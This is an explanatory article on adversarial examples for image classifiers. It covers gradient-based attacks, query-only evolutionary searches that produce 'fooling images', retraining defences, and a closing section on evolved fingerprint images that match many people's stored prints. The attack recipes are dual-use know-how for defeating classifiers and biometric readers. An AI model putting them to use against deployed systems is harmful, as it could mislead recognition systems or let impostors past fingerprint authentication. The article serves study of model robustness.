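# Adversarial Examples Found Without Gradients: Evolved Fooling Images, Query-Based Search and Gradient Masking

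## Background: classifiers, gradients and search without them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after they made barely visible changes to ordinary photographs that caused an image classifier to relabel every one of them "ostrich". Researchers had already fooled linear spam filters in 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025).

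Szegedy and his co-workers found their images using the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's output. Other methods work without the gradient, by repeatedly altering an image and checking the model's output. They often succeed, which is surprising given how many ways there are to alter an image.

### From pixels to confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 brightness values, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is 196,608. The classifier passes this list through a chain of functions called layers. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write a three-layer network as $f(x) = f^{(3)}(f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$ in *Adversarial Examples*. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training sets the weights. The last layer outputs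 one number per class, called a score or "logit", which can be negative and can be any size.

Softmax turns the scores into confidences. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the confidence in class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a three-class model gives a picture the scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for lorry. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. If the cat score rises to 12 and the others stay the same, confidence in "cat" becomes 99.99%.

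A confidence such as 99.99% therefore depends on the gaps between scores, and adding 5 to all three scores would not change it. It does not measure how often the model has been right about similar pictures. Because the confidences always sum to 100%, a model with these three classes cannot output "none of these". The best it can do with a picture that shows none of them is to spread its confidence evenly, and ordinary training does not teach it to do that.

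Studies in this area often use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which most studies use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Following the gradient

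Brightening a single pixel by a tiny amount may change one of the model's outputs, such as the cat score. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel is the partial derivative for that pixel. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one per input value.

Measuring the gradient one colour value at a time on a 256-by-256 colour image would take 196,609 runs of the model. Backpropagation computes the values of the gradient all together. It runs the image through the model, storing what each layer computed, then works back from the output, multiplying the layers' derivatives together by the chain rule. This takes less than six times as much computation as running the model once, and typically two to three times, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Engineers use backpropagation in training to work out how to change the weights, but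 an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to work out how to change the pixels.

What the attacker usually differentiates is the loss, a number that rises as confidence in the correct label falls. Szegedy and his co-workers posed the attack as a minimisation: find the smallest change that moves image $x$ into a chosen wrong class $l$, with all pixel values staying in their legal range. That is hard to solve directly. They solved an easier version, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes as

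$$\text{minimise } \; c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and the loss here is low when the model assigns $x'$ to class $l$. The constant $c$ sets the price of distortion, and the attacker searches for the value that gives the least distorted image that still fools the model. On every network they studied, and for every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found one that was hard to tell from the original.

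Researchers use several definitions of a "small" change to an image. The L2 distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank changes differently. On a 784-pixel digit with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. The first change is smaller by L-infinity and larger by L2, so a claim that a model resists small changes means little without a stated distance and limit.

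Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow minimisation with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y))$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The reason this works is mostly arithmetic. Imagine a class score that is a plain weighted sum of 196,608 inputs, with every weight of size 0.01, and an attacker who may move each input by 1/255, one notch on the usual brightness scale. If every move matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by about 7.7. That would carry "lorry" from last place to first in the example above. If the signs are random, most of the moves cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017.

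Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The error rates they reported are good evidence that the method works, whether or not this explanation is complete. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the method made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, it made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87.15% of test images.

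A year earlier, Szegedy and his co-workers had added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet the network still classified 51% correctly. Their adversarial digits had roughly a sixteenth of that distortion and fooled the network every time. Guessing at random near an image is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples, and a search that doesn't use the gradient needs some other guidance.

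Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the sign step with a smaller stride $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x_t, y))\big)$$

$\Pi$ stands for projection. Whenever a step leaves the permitted distance from the original image, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also trained networks against PGD and measured what is now called robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. Against their strongest attacks,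 robust accuracy was 46% on CIFAR-10 and above 89% on MNIST.

Mądry and colleagues regarded an attacker without gradients as weaker than one with them. That is reasonable as long as the gradients are informative. But some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. Against these defences, the attacker without gradients can be the stronger one.

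### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can run backpropagation. NIST's taxonomy treats this as a worst case, useful mainly for testing how vulnerable a system is. With score access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's confidences but not its weights. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the winning label. Each submitted input is a query, and the operator may charge for queries, cap them, or grow suspicious. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of 164 attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues, gives an example where queries are unlimited because the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine.

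Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that label-only access is the realistic case, since deployed systems rarely return scores. Attacks mostly get stronger as the attacker sees more. But Suya and colleagues studied an intermediate case, where the model returns confidences for only its top few labels, and found that the best attack they could adapt to it did worse than existing label-only attacks. An attacker can always ignore the confidences, so the result must reflect how little work had gone into that setting.

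### Three meanings of "without gradients"

The phrase covers three different things, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another.

Gradient estimation still follows a gradient, but obtains it from queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual recipe. Let $f(x)$ be the lead of the top label over the runner-up, which is 73 percentage points in the cat example. Draw $m$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, nudge the image a small distance $\mu$ along each, and compute

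$$\hat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu} \, u_i$$

The attacker averages the directions, weighting each by how much the lead changed along it. This average approximates the true gradient, so the attacker steps against it to shrink the lead, then projects back inside the limit as in PGD. One estimate takes $m + 1$ queries, or 51 with 50 directions. Measuring a large image pixel by pixel would take 196,609 queries but give a much more accurate estimate.

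Direct search tests changes to the image without estimating a gradient. In its simplest form, which Javeri and colleagues also describe, the attacker makes one random change, queries the model on the result, and keeps the change if the lead fell by any amount. Direct search can also work from labels alone. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however distorted, and takes random steps towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. Suya and his co-workers note that because such methods use no derivatives, they also apply to models that have none, where estimating a gradient would make no sense.

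A transfer attack uses gradients from a substitute model instead of the target. The attacker trains or downloads the substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target, with no practice queries. This works because different networks share some of their mistakes, though how many varies widely. When Szegedy and his co-workers tested adversarial digits across six MNIST models, the digits caused error rates from 2% to 87.1% on models they were not made for.

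Published classifications do not match these three exactly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) divides attacks by limited-access attackers into score-based, decision-based (label-only) and transfer-based, which mixes what the attacker sees with what the attacker does. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) sorts mainly by method, into gradient-based, random-search and transfer-based attacks. The 2017 Boundary Attack paper described score-based attacks as conceptually estimating the gradient numerically. That description was fair at the time but is now out of date, because many attacks with score access search directly instead. Several label-only methods also estimate the gradient.

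The SoK survey reports that, on neural networks, gradient estimation works better when the goal is to make the change as small as possible, while methods that don't estimate gradients tend to work better when the change only has to stay within a fixed limit, especially an L-infinity limit.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm is direct search with many candidates at once. It keeps a population, here a set of images, and rates each one with a fitness function. For an attacker with score access, the obvious fitness function is the model's confidence in a target label. The algorithm keeps the fittest images (selection) and discards the rest. It then makes new images by copying the remaining ones with small random changes (mutation) and, in some versions, by combining parts of two of them (crossover). It queries the model on the new images and repeats the process.

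Suppose the target label is "lion" and the population starts as random static. One image gets 2% confidence. A mutated copy of it gets 3%, so the copy survives, although neither looks like anything. Over a few hundred generations, the confidence can rise substantially. Each new image takes one query, so 100 new images per generation for 200 generations takes 20,000 queries. The simple search that keeps a change only if it helps is the same loop with a population of one and no crossover.

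The climb depends on those small differences in confidence. With label-only access, the attacker can't tell 2% from 3%, so selection on the target label can't favor any image until the model assigns one that label. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image the model already mislabels and judges progress by distance to the original, which the attacker can measure without querying the model.

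Depending on how images are encoded, mutation changes either the pixels directly or a compact description from which a program draws the image. The choice of encoding strongly affects which images the search is likely to reach.

### Fooling images and perturbed images

A perturbed image starts as a real picture and stays within a stated distance of it, so that people still see what was there before. A fooling image has no original and can be any arrangement of pixels in which people recognize no object but which the classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who are known for evolving such images, coined the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014).

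The rule a search follows and the region it may explore are separate choices. Researchers have used both gradients and evolution to make both perturbed images and fooling images.

| Region searched | Follows the target's gradient | Uses only the target's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a real image | Sign method (Goodfellow and colleagues); PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) |
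| Anywhere | Gradient ascent (Nguyen and colleagues) | Evolution (Nguyen and colleagues) |

The bottom row comes from a single paper. Besides evolving images, the paper describes a gradient search that started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient upwards until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognizable, though they looked quite different from the evolved ones. Fooling images therefore exist because of the classifier, not because of evolution, although the search method affects which ones are found.

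The region also determines what a result can prove. Robust accuracy counts only images within the limit, so a network could score well on it and still label static a lion with 99% confidence. For a perturbed image, the limit replaces human judgement, because if the change is small enough, nobody needs to check that the picture still shows a cat. A fooling image has no such limit, so people have to look at it to establish that it is unrecognizable.

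## Experiments that evolve an image from nothing

Nguyen and colleagues found fooling images by accident. They paired an evolutionary program that drew images with classifiers that labelled them, hoping to produce recognizable pictures of objects such as starfish and baseballs. Most of the images instead looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifiers labelled them with near certainty.

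The experiments used two networks. LeNet, a small network for reading digits, got 0.94% of MNIST test images wrong. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, gave the wrong first answer on 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. Both networks are now outdated, and a decade later a team in Michigan examined whether the findings still held for newer ones.

Nguyen and his co-workers had the weights of both networks, but their evolutionary search used only the confidence scores the networks returned for each image, so anyone who could get those scores for every class could have run it.

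### One champion per class

A basic evolutionary search targets one label, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 labels would take 1,000 runs. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that works on all the labels in one run. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its general form. The user divides the possible solutions into cells by chosen features, and the program looks for the best solution in each cell. One of the paper's examples is a search for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

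For fooling images, each cell is one of the classifier's labels, and the best image is the one with the highest confidence in that label. The search goes like this:

1. Make a batch of random images and query the network on each. For every class, store the image with the highest confidence so far. This is the class's champion.
2. Pick a champion at random, from any class, and copy it.
3. Mutate the copy.
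4. Query the network on the copy, which returns a confidence for every class.
5. Wherever the copy scores higher than a class's champion, it becomes the new champion of that class. Return to step 2.

Suppose the current champions score 2% for lion, 5% for bagel and 1% for maze. The program mutates a copy of the bagel champion, and the network scores the copy 3% for lion, 4% for bagel and 0.5% for maze. A search aimed only at bagels would discard the copy because its bagel score is lower than its parent's, but MAP-Elites keeps it as the new lion champion.

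This is called goal switching. Mouret and Clune give it as a reason why searching for many goals at once can beat searching for each one separately, and they cite an experiment in which it did. But the fooling results don't seem to depend on goal switching. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one label at a time gave the same results but took more computation, although they don't show the data.

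Any search that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, an image that every small change makes worse even though much better images exist further away. Following a gradient has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues list local optima among the reasons their experiment could have failed to reach high confidences.

### Two ways to encode an image

Mutation acts on an image's genome, the list of numbers from which the program draws it. Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of genome.

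In the direct encoding, the genome is the image, with one brightness value per pixel for MNIST and three values per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness) for ImageNet. Each value starts as a random number from 0 to 255. When the program mutates an image, each value has a 10% chance of changing at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations, so later mutations change fewer values on average. Small changes to a value are more likely than large ones.

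The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This small network, separate from the classifier, takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. The program runs it once for every pixel to draw the picture. *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (Stanley, 2006) proposed CPPNs as a simplified model of how embryos form. Chemical concentrations that vary smoothly across an embryo indicate each part's position, and Stanley argued that a few simple functions of position could replace these gradients without any simulated growth. CPPNs were attractive in practice because a short genome can describe a large pattern, and short genomes are easier to search.

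Each node in a CPPN applies a simple function. Nguyen and colleagues allowed four: sine, Gaussian, sigmoid (a smooth step from low to high) and linear. A Gaussian node produces symmetry. Take a row of five pixels at positions $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, and a node that computes

$$g(x) = e^{-x^2}$$

The outputs are about 0.02, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.02. Multiplying by 255 gives brightness values of 5, 94, 255, 94 and 5. The row is bright in the middle and fades equally on both sides, because squaring removes the minus sign. If every row has these values, the picture is a bright vertical bar.

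A sine node produces repetition. Number the rows $y = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and compute

$$s(y) = \sin\left(\frac{\pi y}{2}\right)$$

This gives the values 0, 1, 0 and −1, which then repeat. Rescaled to brightness, these values make the rows mid-grey, white, mid-grey and black. An image 256 rows high has 64 copies of this pattern.

Nodes can also feed into one another. If the sine node receives the Gaussian node's output instead of $y$, it produces vertical stripes, with the left half of the image mirroring the right. The halves match because the Gaussian has the same value at −2 and 2, and so does anything calculated from it alone.

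A single mutation could change $\pi/2$ in the sine node to $\pi/4$. This would make the stripes twice as tall across the whole picture, leaving 32 copies instead of 64. A directly encoded image would need many thousands of separate mutations that happened to match to produce the same change. Evolution can also add nodes and connections to a CPPN and swap one function for another. The networks start with no hidden nodes, so the first pictures are simple and the complicated ones come later.

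People had already evolved recognizable pictures with this encoding, so it was reasonable to hope for more. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from the CPPNs behind them. Its CPPNs received each pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors started from abstract shapes and evolved butterflies, skulls and cars.

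Nguyen and colleagues ran some Picbreeder images through AlexNet, and the top label was often related to the name the image's breeder had chosen. The encoding can therefore produce images that both people and the classifier recognize. If a search guided by AlexNet's confidence produces images that people don't recognize, the encoding's limits can't fully explain that result.

### Results on digits and on photographs

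On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding produced static that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, for all ten digits, in fewer than 50 generations. The indirect encoding took only a few generations. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings.

Some of the evolved images look like static, but the CPPN images contain strokes and bars, some of which recur from run to run. In 50 independent runs, images for the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Runs also tended to produce similar patterns for 3 and 8, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. Evolution seems to have found the features that LeNet uses to tell digits apart and left out the rest of each digit.

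Nguyen and colleagues tested whether LeNet was easy to fool only because it had overfit its small training set of 60,000 digits. For this they used AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs.

AlexNet was hard to fool with the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%. For 45 classes, however, evolution produced images that AlexNet labeled with at least 99% confidence, even though they still looked like noise to anyone who did not know the label. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many of its images passed 99.99%.

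The low figure for the direct encoding may be due as much to the search as to AlexNet. At the starting rate, a mutation changes about 19,700 of an image's 196,608 numbers. After ten halvings it changes about 19, and after fifteen it changes fewer than one on average. If the program followed the published schedule literally, more than half of the copies made after generation 15,000 were identical to their parents, and the search made very little progress in the last quarter of the run.

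*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports AlexNet's confidence on all 50,000 validation photographs. The median was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for photographs where its top answer was right and 33.7% where it was wrong. At 88.11%, the typical evolved champion therefore scored slightly higher than the typical photograph that AlexNet got right.

The comparison favours the evolved images in one respect, since each was produced by a long selection for high confidence and the photographs were not. Random CPPN images would presumably score much lower, but an attacker can choose to submit the evolved ones. An operator who rejected every image scoring below 88% confidence would lose more than half of the correctly labelled photographs and still accept about half of the evolved images.

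### What the evolved images contained

The images evolved for ImageNet labels often contain something associated with their label. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. A few look quite like the real object once you know the label, though proper tests are needed to find out how well people recognize them.

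Many of the pictures also repeat one element many times. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so it might have had nothing to do with the classifier. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand, and in many images confidence dropped a little. The extra copies had therefore been raising confidence, which is strange if the network has learned what whole objects look like, because too many buttons make an image look less like a real remote control. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. The evidence fits this conclusion but is modest, since it consists of small changes in confidence after hand edits to selected images.

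The images also show traces of goal switching. Within one run, three kinds of lizard ended up with similar champions, and so did three breeds of toy dog. In a second run, each group ended up with a different design. There are evidently many ways to fool AlexNet on the same class, and the result of a run depends partly on the ancestor it happened to start from.

Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to evolve fooling images for, with confidences well below the rest. ImageNet has far more classes for dogs and cats than for categories such as cars. One of the two explanations Nguyen and colleagues offered is that AlexNet saw more pictures of dogs and cats in training, so it overfitted less on them and was harder to fool. If so, training on larger datasets should make networks harder to fool.

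The other explanation is that softmax divides confidence among classes with similar scores, so an image must score high for one breed and low for all similar breeds. Suppose a picture scores 12 for Japanese spaniel, 11 for each of three other spaniels, and a negligible amount for everything else. Confidence in "Japanese spaniel" is then only 47.5%, although it would be close to 100% without the three rivals. If this explanation is right, datasets with more classes should help, at least where the classes resemble each other.

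Both explanations may be true, and the experiment can't separate them, but they have quite different implications for safety. If softmax is responsible, a dog-like pattern fools AlexNet as much as a starfish-like one does, but AlexNet splits its confidence among several breeds. Comparing the raw scores before softmax would be one way to find out.

### Whether the images fool other networks

An image evolved against one network might exploit a quirk of that network's weights. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They evolved images against each network and showed them to the other.

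On ImageNet, the second network gave the same top answer as the first for 64.4% of the images, where chance would be about 0.1%. But both networks were at least 99% confident in that answer for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident for 27.3%. When the networks agreed, the one the image had evolved against was nearly always more confident. Each image thus exploits something common to both networks as well as something specific to the one it evolved against.

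Agreement fell when the architectures differed. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014, and GoogLeNet gave the intended label to 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. At these rates, an attacker who could submit only one image, with no practice queries, would usually fail, but one who could submit twenty would probably succeed.

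Evolution can also target several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a close variant of AlexNet) as the fitness. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had images with an average confidence of 90% or more, and the median was 65.2%.

The 231 images fooled all three networks, because an average of 90% requires at least 70% from each. But the median is what one might see if evolution had fooled the two near-identical networks and not GoogLeNet, since two scores of 100% and one of zero average 66.7%. Requiring agreement between networks that differ more may be a better defence than the median suggests, though it clearly isn't a complete one.

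Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, tested ten networks, most of them newer than AlexNet, on 10,000 of the original evolved images. The ten included ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, all much deeper than AlexNet. The researchers picked out 20 images that at least nine of the ten networks labelled alike, with a median confidence of 92.61%. Because they were looking for widely shared errors, the 20 images can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but they do show that some images evolved in the AlexNet era fool networks that played no part in their evolution.

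### Re-running the search on later networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt both evolutionary searches and tested them directly against AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Like AlexNet, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors over the picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how the squares relate to one another.

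They also added a much simpler search, called SPOOF, which has no population, crossover or CPPN. It starts from a black image. At each step it picks one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, sets that channel to a random value, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target label rises.

The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, from five runs of each search.

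| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect encoding, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Direct encoding, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Indirect encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

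The first two AlexNet figures are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the old result replicates. In the fourth row, however, a larger population and more generations brought the direct encoding to 99.91% on AlexNet, slightly above the indirect encoding at the same budget. The original search had stopped too early to show that AlexNet could be fooled by static, and the advantage of CPPNs was that they needed fewer queries.

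The CPPN runs were slow in wall-clock time because they ran a small network for every pixel of every candidate image. The larger runs took 74 to 78 hours on a modern data-centre chip. SPOOF took between 12 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes.

ViT-B/16 was very easy to fool with noise. Direct encoding raised its confidence to 95.08% at the original budget, while both convolutional networks stayed below 30%. SPOOF needed only 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16 assigns high confidence to many noise-like images. That may be right, but one transformer is weak evidence about transformers in general, since the three networks differ in size and training as well as design.

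They also describe ResNet-50 as the hardest of the three to fool with the two evolutionary searches. It has the lowest median in three of the four evolutionary rows, but AlexNet's is slightly lower with the direct encoding at its original budget. The ranking also depends on the attack, since ResNet-50 ends with a higher median than AlexNet under SPOOF.

SPOOF is the most surprising of the three searches because it does so little. It changed between 1% and 4% of the pixels, so the finished images are nearly black with scattered coloured dots. For most classes, a search can evidently start from a blank image and reach near-certainty by changing one value at a time, with each change raising the network's confidence. The mean confidence on AlexNet was 75.42%, far below the median, so a minority of classes stayed at lower confidence, possibly because the search got stuck in local optima. According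 to Gupta and colleagues, an earlier method that evolved a few dots on a blank canvas had worked on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet.

Fooling images therefore work on transformers as well as on AlexNet. ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, though, and none of these runs involved the large models of 2026 that handle both text and images. The closest experiment is CLIPMasterPrints, which searched for images that fool a model for matching pictures to captions.

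### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious remedy is to train the network on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a first network, added them to the training set under a new label, "fooling image", and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new images against the second network.

On MNIST they repeated this training until they had fifteen networks. The second trained on 6,000 fooling images, and each later one on 1,000 more, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Each new network learned to reject the old fooling images, but evolution found others that fooled it. Median confidence in newly evolved images was 97.42% for the second network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It dipped to 72.52% for the fourth and 76.13% for the seventh but recovered each time.

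On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the new AlexNet was as accurate on ordinary photographs as the old one. To get this effect, Nguyen and colleagues had to weight the training heavily toward fooling images, using 9,000 of them against about 1,300 photographs in a normal class. Without the extra weight, retraining did not prevent fooling.

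They suspect that CPPN images are easy to tell from photographs but hard to tell from handwritten digits, which are also smooth strokes on a plain background. In a further test that supports this, the retrained AlexNet classified 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures as "fooling images", although they were unlike any it had trained on. It had learned to recognize the style of CPPN images. The choice of training images probably encouraged this, because half of them came from the first generation of each run, before selection had made them much better at fooling a network.

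The 11.7% is limited evidence because Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network but did not change the attack, which still used CPPNs to generate images after the network had learned to recognize CPPN images. They reported no test of the retrained network against images resembling static or images made with the gradient. Retraining can also introduce a new kind of mistake, in which the network labels a recognizable butterfly a "fooling image" because of how it was drawn.

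Gupta and colleagues also tried retraining, with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class, but it helped much less. The CPPN search still reached 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet, down from 90.81%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they retrained only the last layer of each network, while the original experiment trained the whole network for about ten days. The last layer can only reweight the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features don't capture what makes a CPPN image odd, reweighting them will do little to help the network recognize one.

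This lighter retraining sharply weakened one search, the direct encoding, whose median on ResNet-50 fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But SPOOF reached 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50 when allowed 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000. In both papers, retraining helped only against a particular way of making images.

### The same experiment with gradients

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a gradient search, starting from the average ImageNet picture, and its images were mostly unrecognizable too. This is evidence against the idea that evolved images look strange because evolution doesn't use information about how each pixel affects the output. Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar gradient search from random pixels, and their images passed 99% confidence on both AlexNet and ResNet-18.

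The gradient search produced more recognizable pictures when Nguyen and colleagues added rules beyond maximizing confidence. After each step they shrank the image slightly towards the average ImageNet picture, and in some versions they also blurred it. Shrinking alone gave images with an average confidence of 98.6%. With stronger blurring, some pictures became clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. The hints of dogs and cups came from these added rules. Maximizing confidence alone did not favor recognizable pictures in either kind of search, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to classifiers learning only to tell classes apart.

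Searches without gradients have produced CPPN patterns, full-colour static and SPOOF's dotted black squares, which look nothing like each other. Most of the difference comes from the encoding and the starting image. The lack of a gradient therefore explains little about how fooling images look, and it doesn't explain why they exist.

Without a gradient, the search takes thousands of queries per class, because each query shows only whether one mutation helped. A single backward pass through AlexNet would show how every pixel value affects the output. But the search needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can submit images and see the model's confidences can run it. A defence that blocks backpropagation but still returns accurate confidences would not slow it down.

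## Experiments that search a smaller space: generator codes, poses and rotations

Searches without gradients need many queries mainly because an image has so many values to change. When there are $n$ values, a small step in a random direction typically changes the model's score by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. For a 256-by-256 colour image, this ratio is about 1/443. With 100 values it is 1/10, and with three it is more than 1/2.

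A search therefore gets easier if it has fewer quantities to vary, which was the advantage of CPPNs. Other researchers have searched the input codes of image generators, the poses of 3D objects, the angles of photographs and the wording of instructions to an image editor. But such a search finds only the mistakes that varying those few quantities can produce.

### Evolving a generator's input

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. With a generator trained on fingerprints, most codes produce something that looks like a fingerprint. Latent variable evolution searches over these codes. It tries a code, the generator produces the image, and the model under attack scores the image.

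The usual search algorithm is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Instead of mutating stored images, it keeps a description of where good codes are likely to lie: a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $m$, an overall width $\sigma$ and a shape $C$. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from the cloud. Each one is $x_k = m + \sigma y_k$, where $y_k$ is random and follows the shape $C$.
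2. Turn each code into an image, query the model, and rank the codes by score.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weight on the best code.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions that led to good codes.
5. Look at the centre's recent moves. If they point the same way, widen the cloud, and if they cancel out, narrow it. Return to step 1.

Suppose each code has two numbers, the centre is at (0, 0) and the batch has six codes. Hansen's default weights for the best three are about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. If those three are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), the centre moves to about (1.6, 0.9). In its simplest form, the stretching in step 4 is

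$$C \leftarrow (1 - c)\,C + c\, y y^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where $y$ is the best code's step from the old centre and $c$ is a small learning rate. After a successful step of (2, 1), the cloud produces more codes in which both numbers rise or fall together.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so changing the model's scores without changing their order does not affect the search.

The method does not scale to raw pixels. The shape $C$ has 5,050 separate entries for a code of 100 numbers, but about 19 billion for a 256-by-256 colour image. The learning rate must also shrink roughly as $1/n^2$, so the cloud's shape adapts very slowly in thousands of dimensions.

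### Fingerprints that match many people

*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced latent variable evolution to attack fingerprint readers. The small sensor on a phone captures only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a new one that matches any of them, which gives an impostor several chances to match. The researchers looked for a single image that would match as many people as possible.

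They trained one generator on prints from a touch sensor and another on prints from inked fingers, each taking a code of 100 numbers. CMA-ES then searched for a high-scoring code for three days per image. The score was the number of people whose stored prints the image matched, according to the commercial program VeriFinger. The program gave no gradient, and a gradient of this score would have been useless because the score is a whole number and most tiny changes to a code don't change it.

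The results depend on how strict the matcher is. At a middle setting, two prints from different people match 0.1% of the time. Each person had 12 stored prints, so an ordinary print should match about 1.2% of people if the comparisons are independent. The best evolved image matched 22.5% of the 360 people held back from the search. The figure was above 75% at a looser setting of 1%, but only 1.1%, or four people, at a strict setting of 0.01%.

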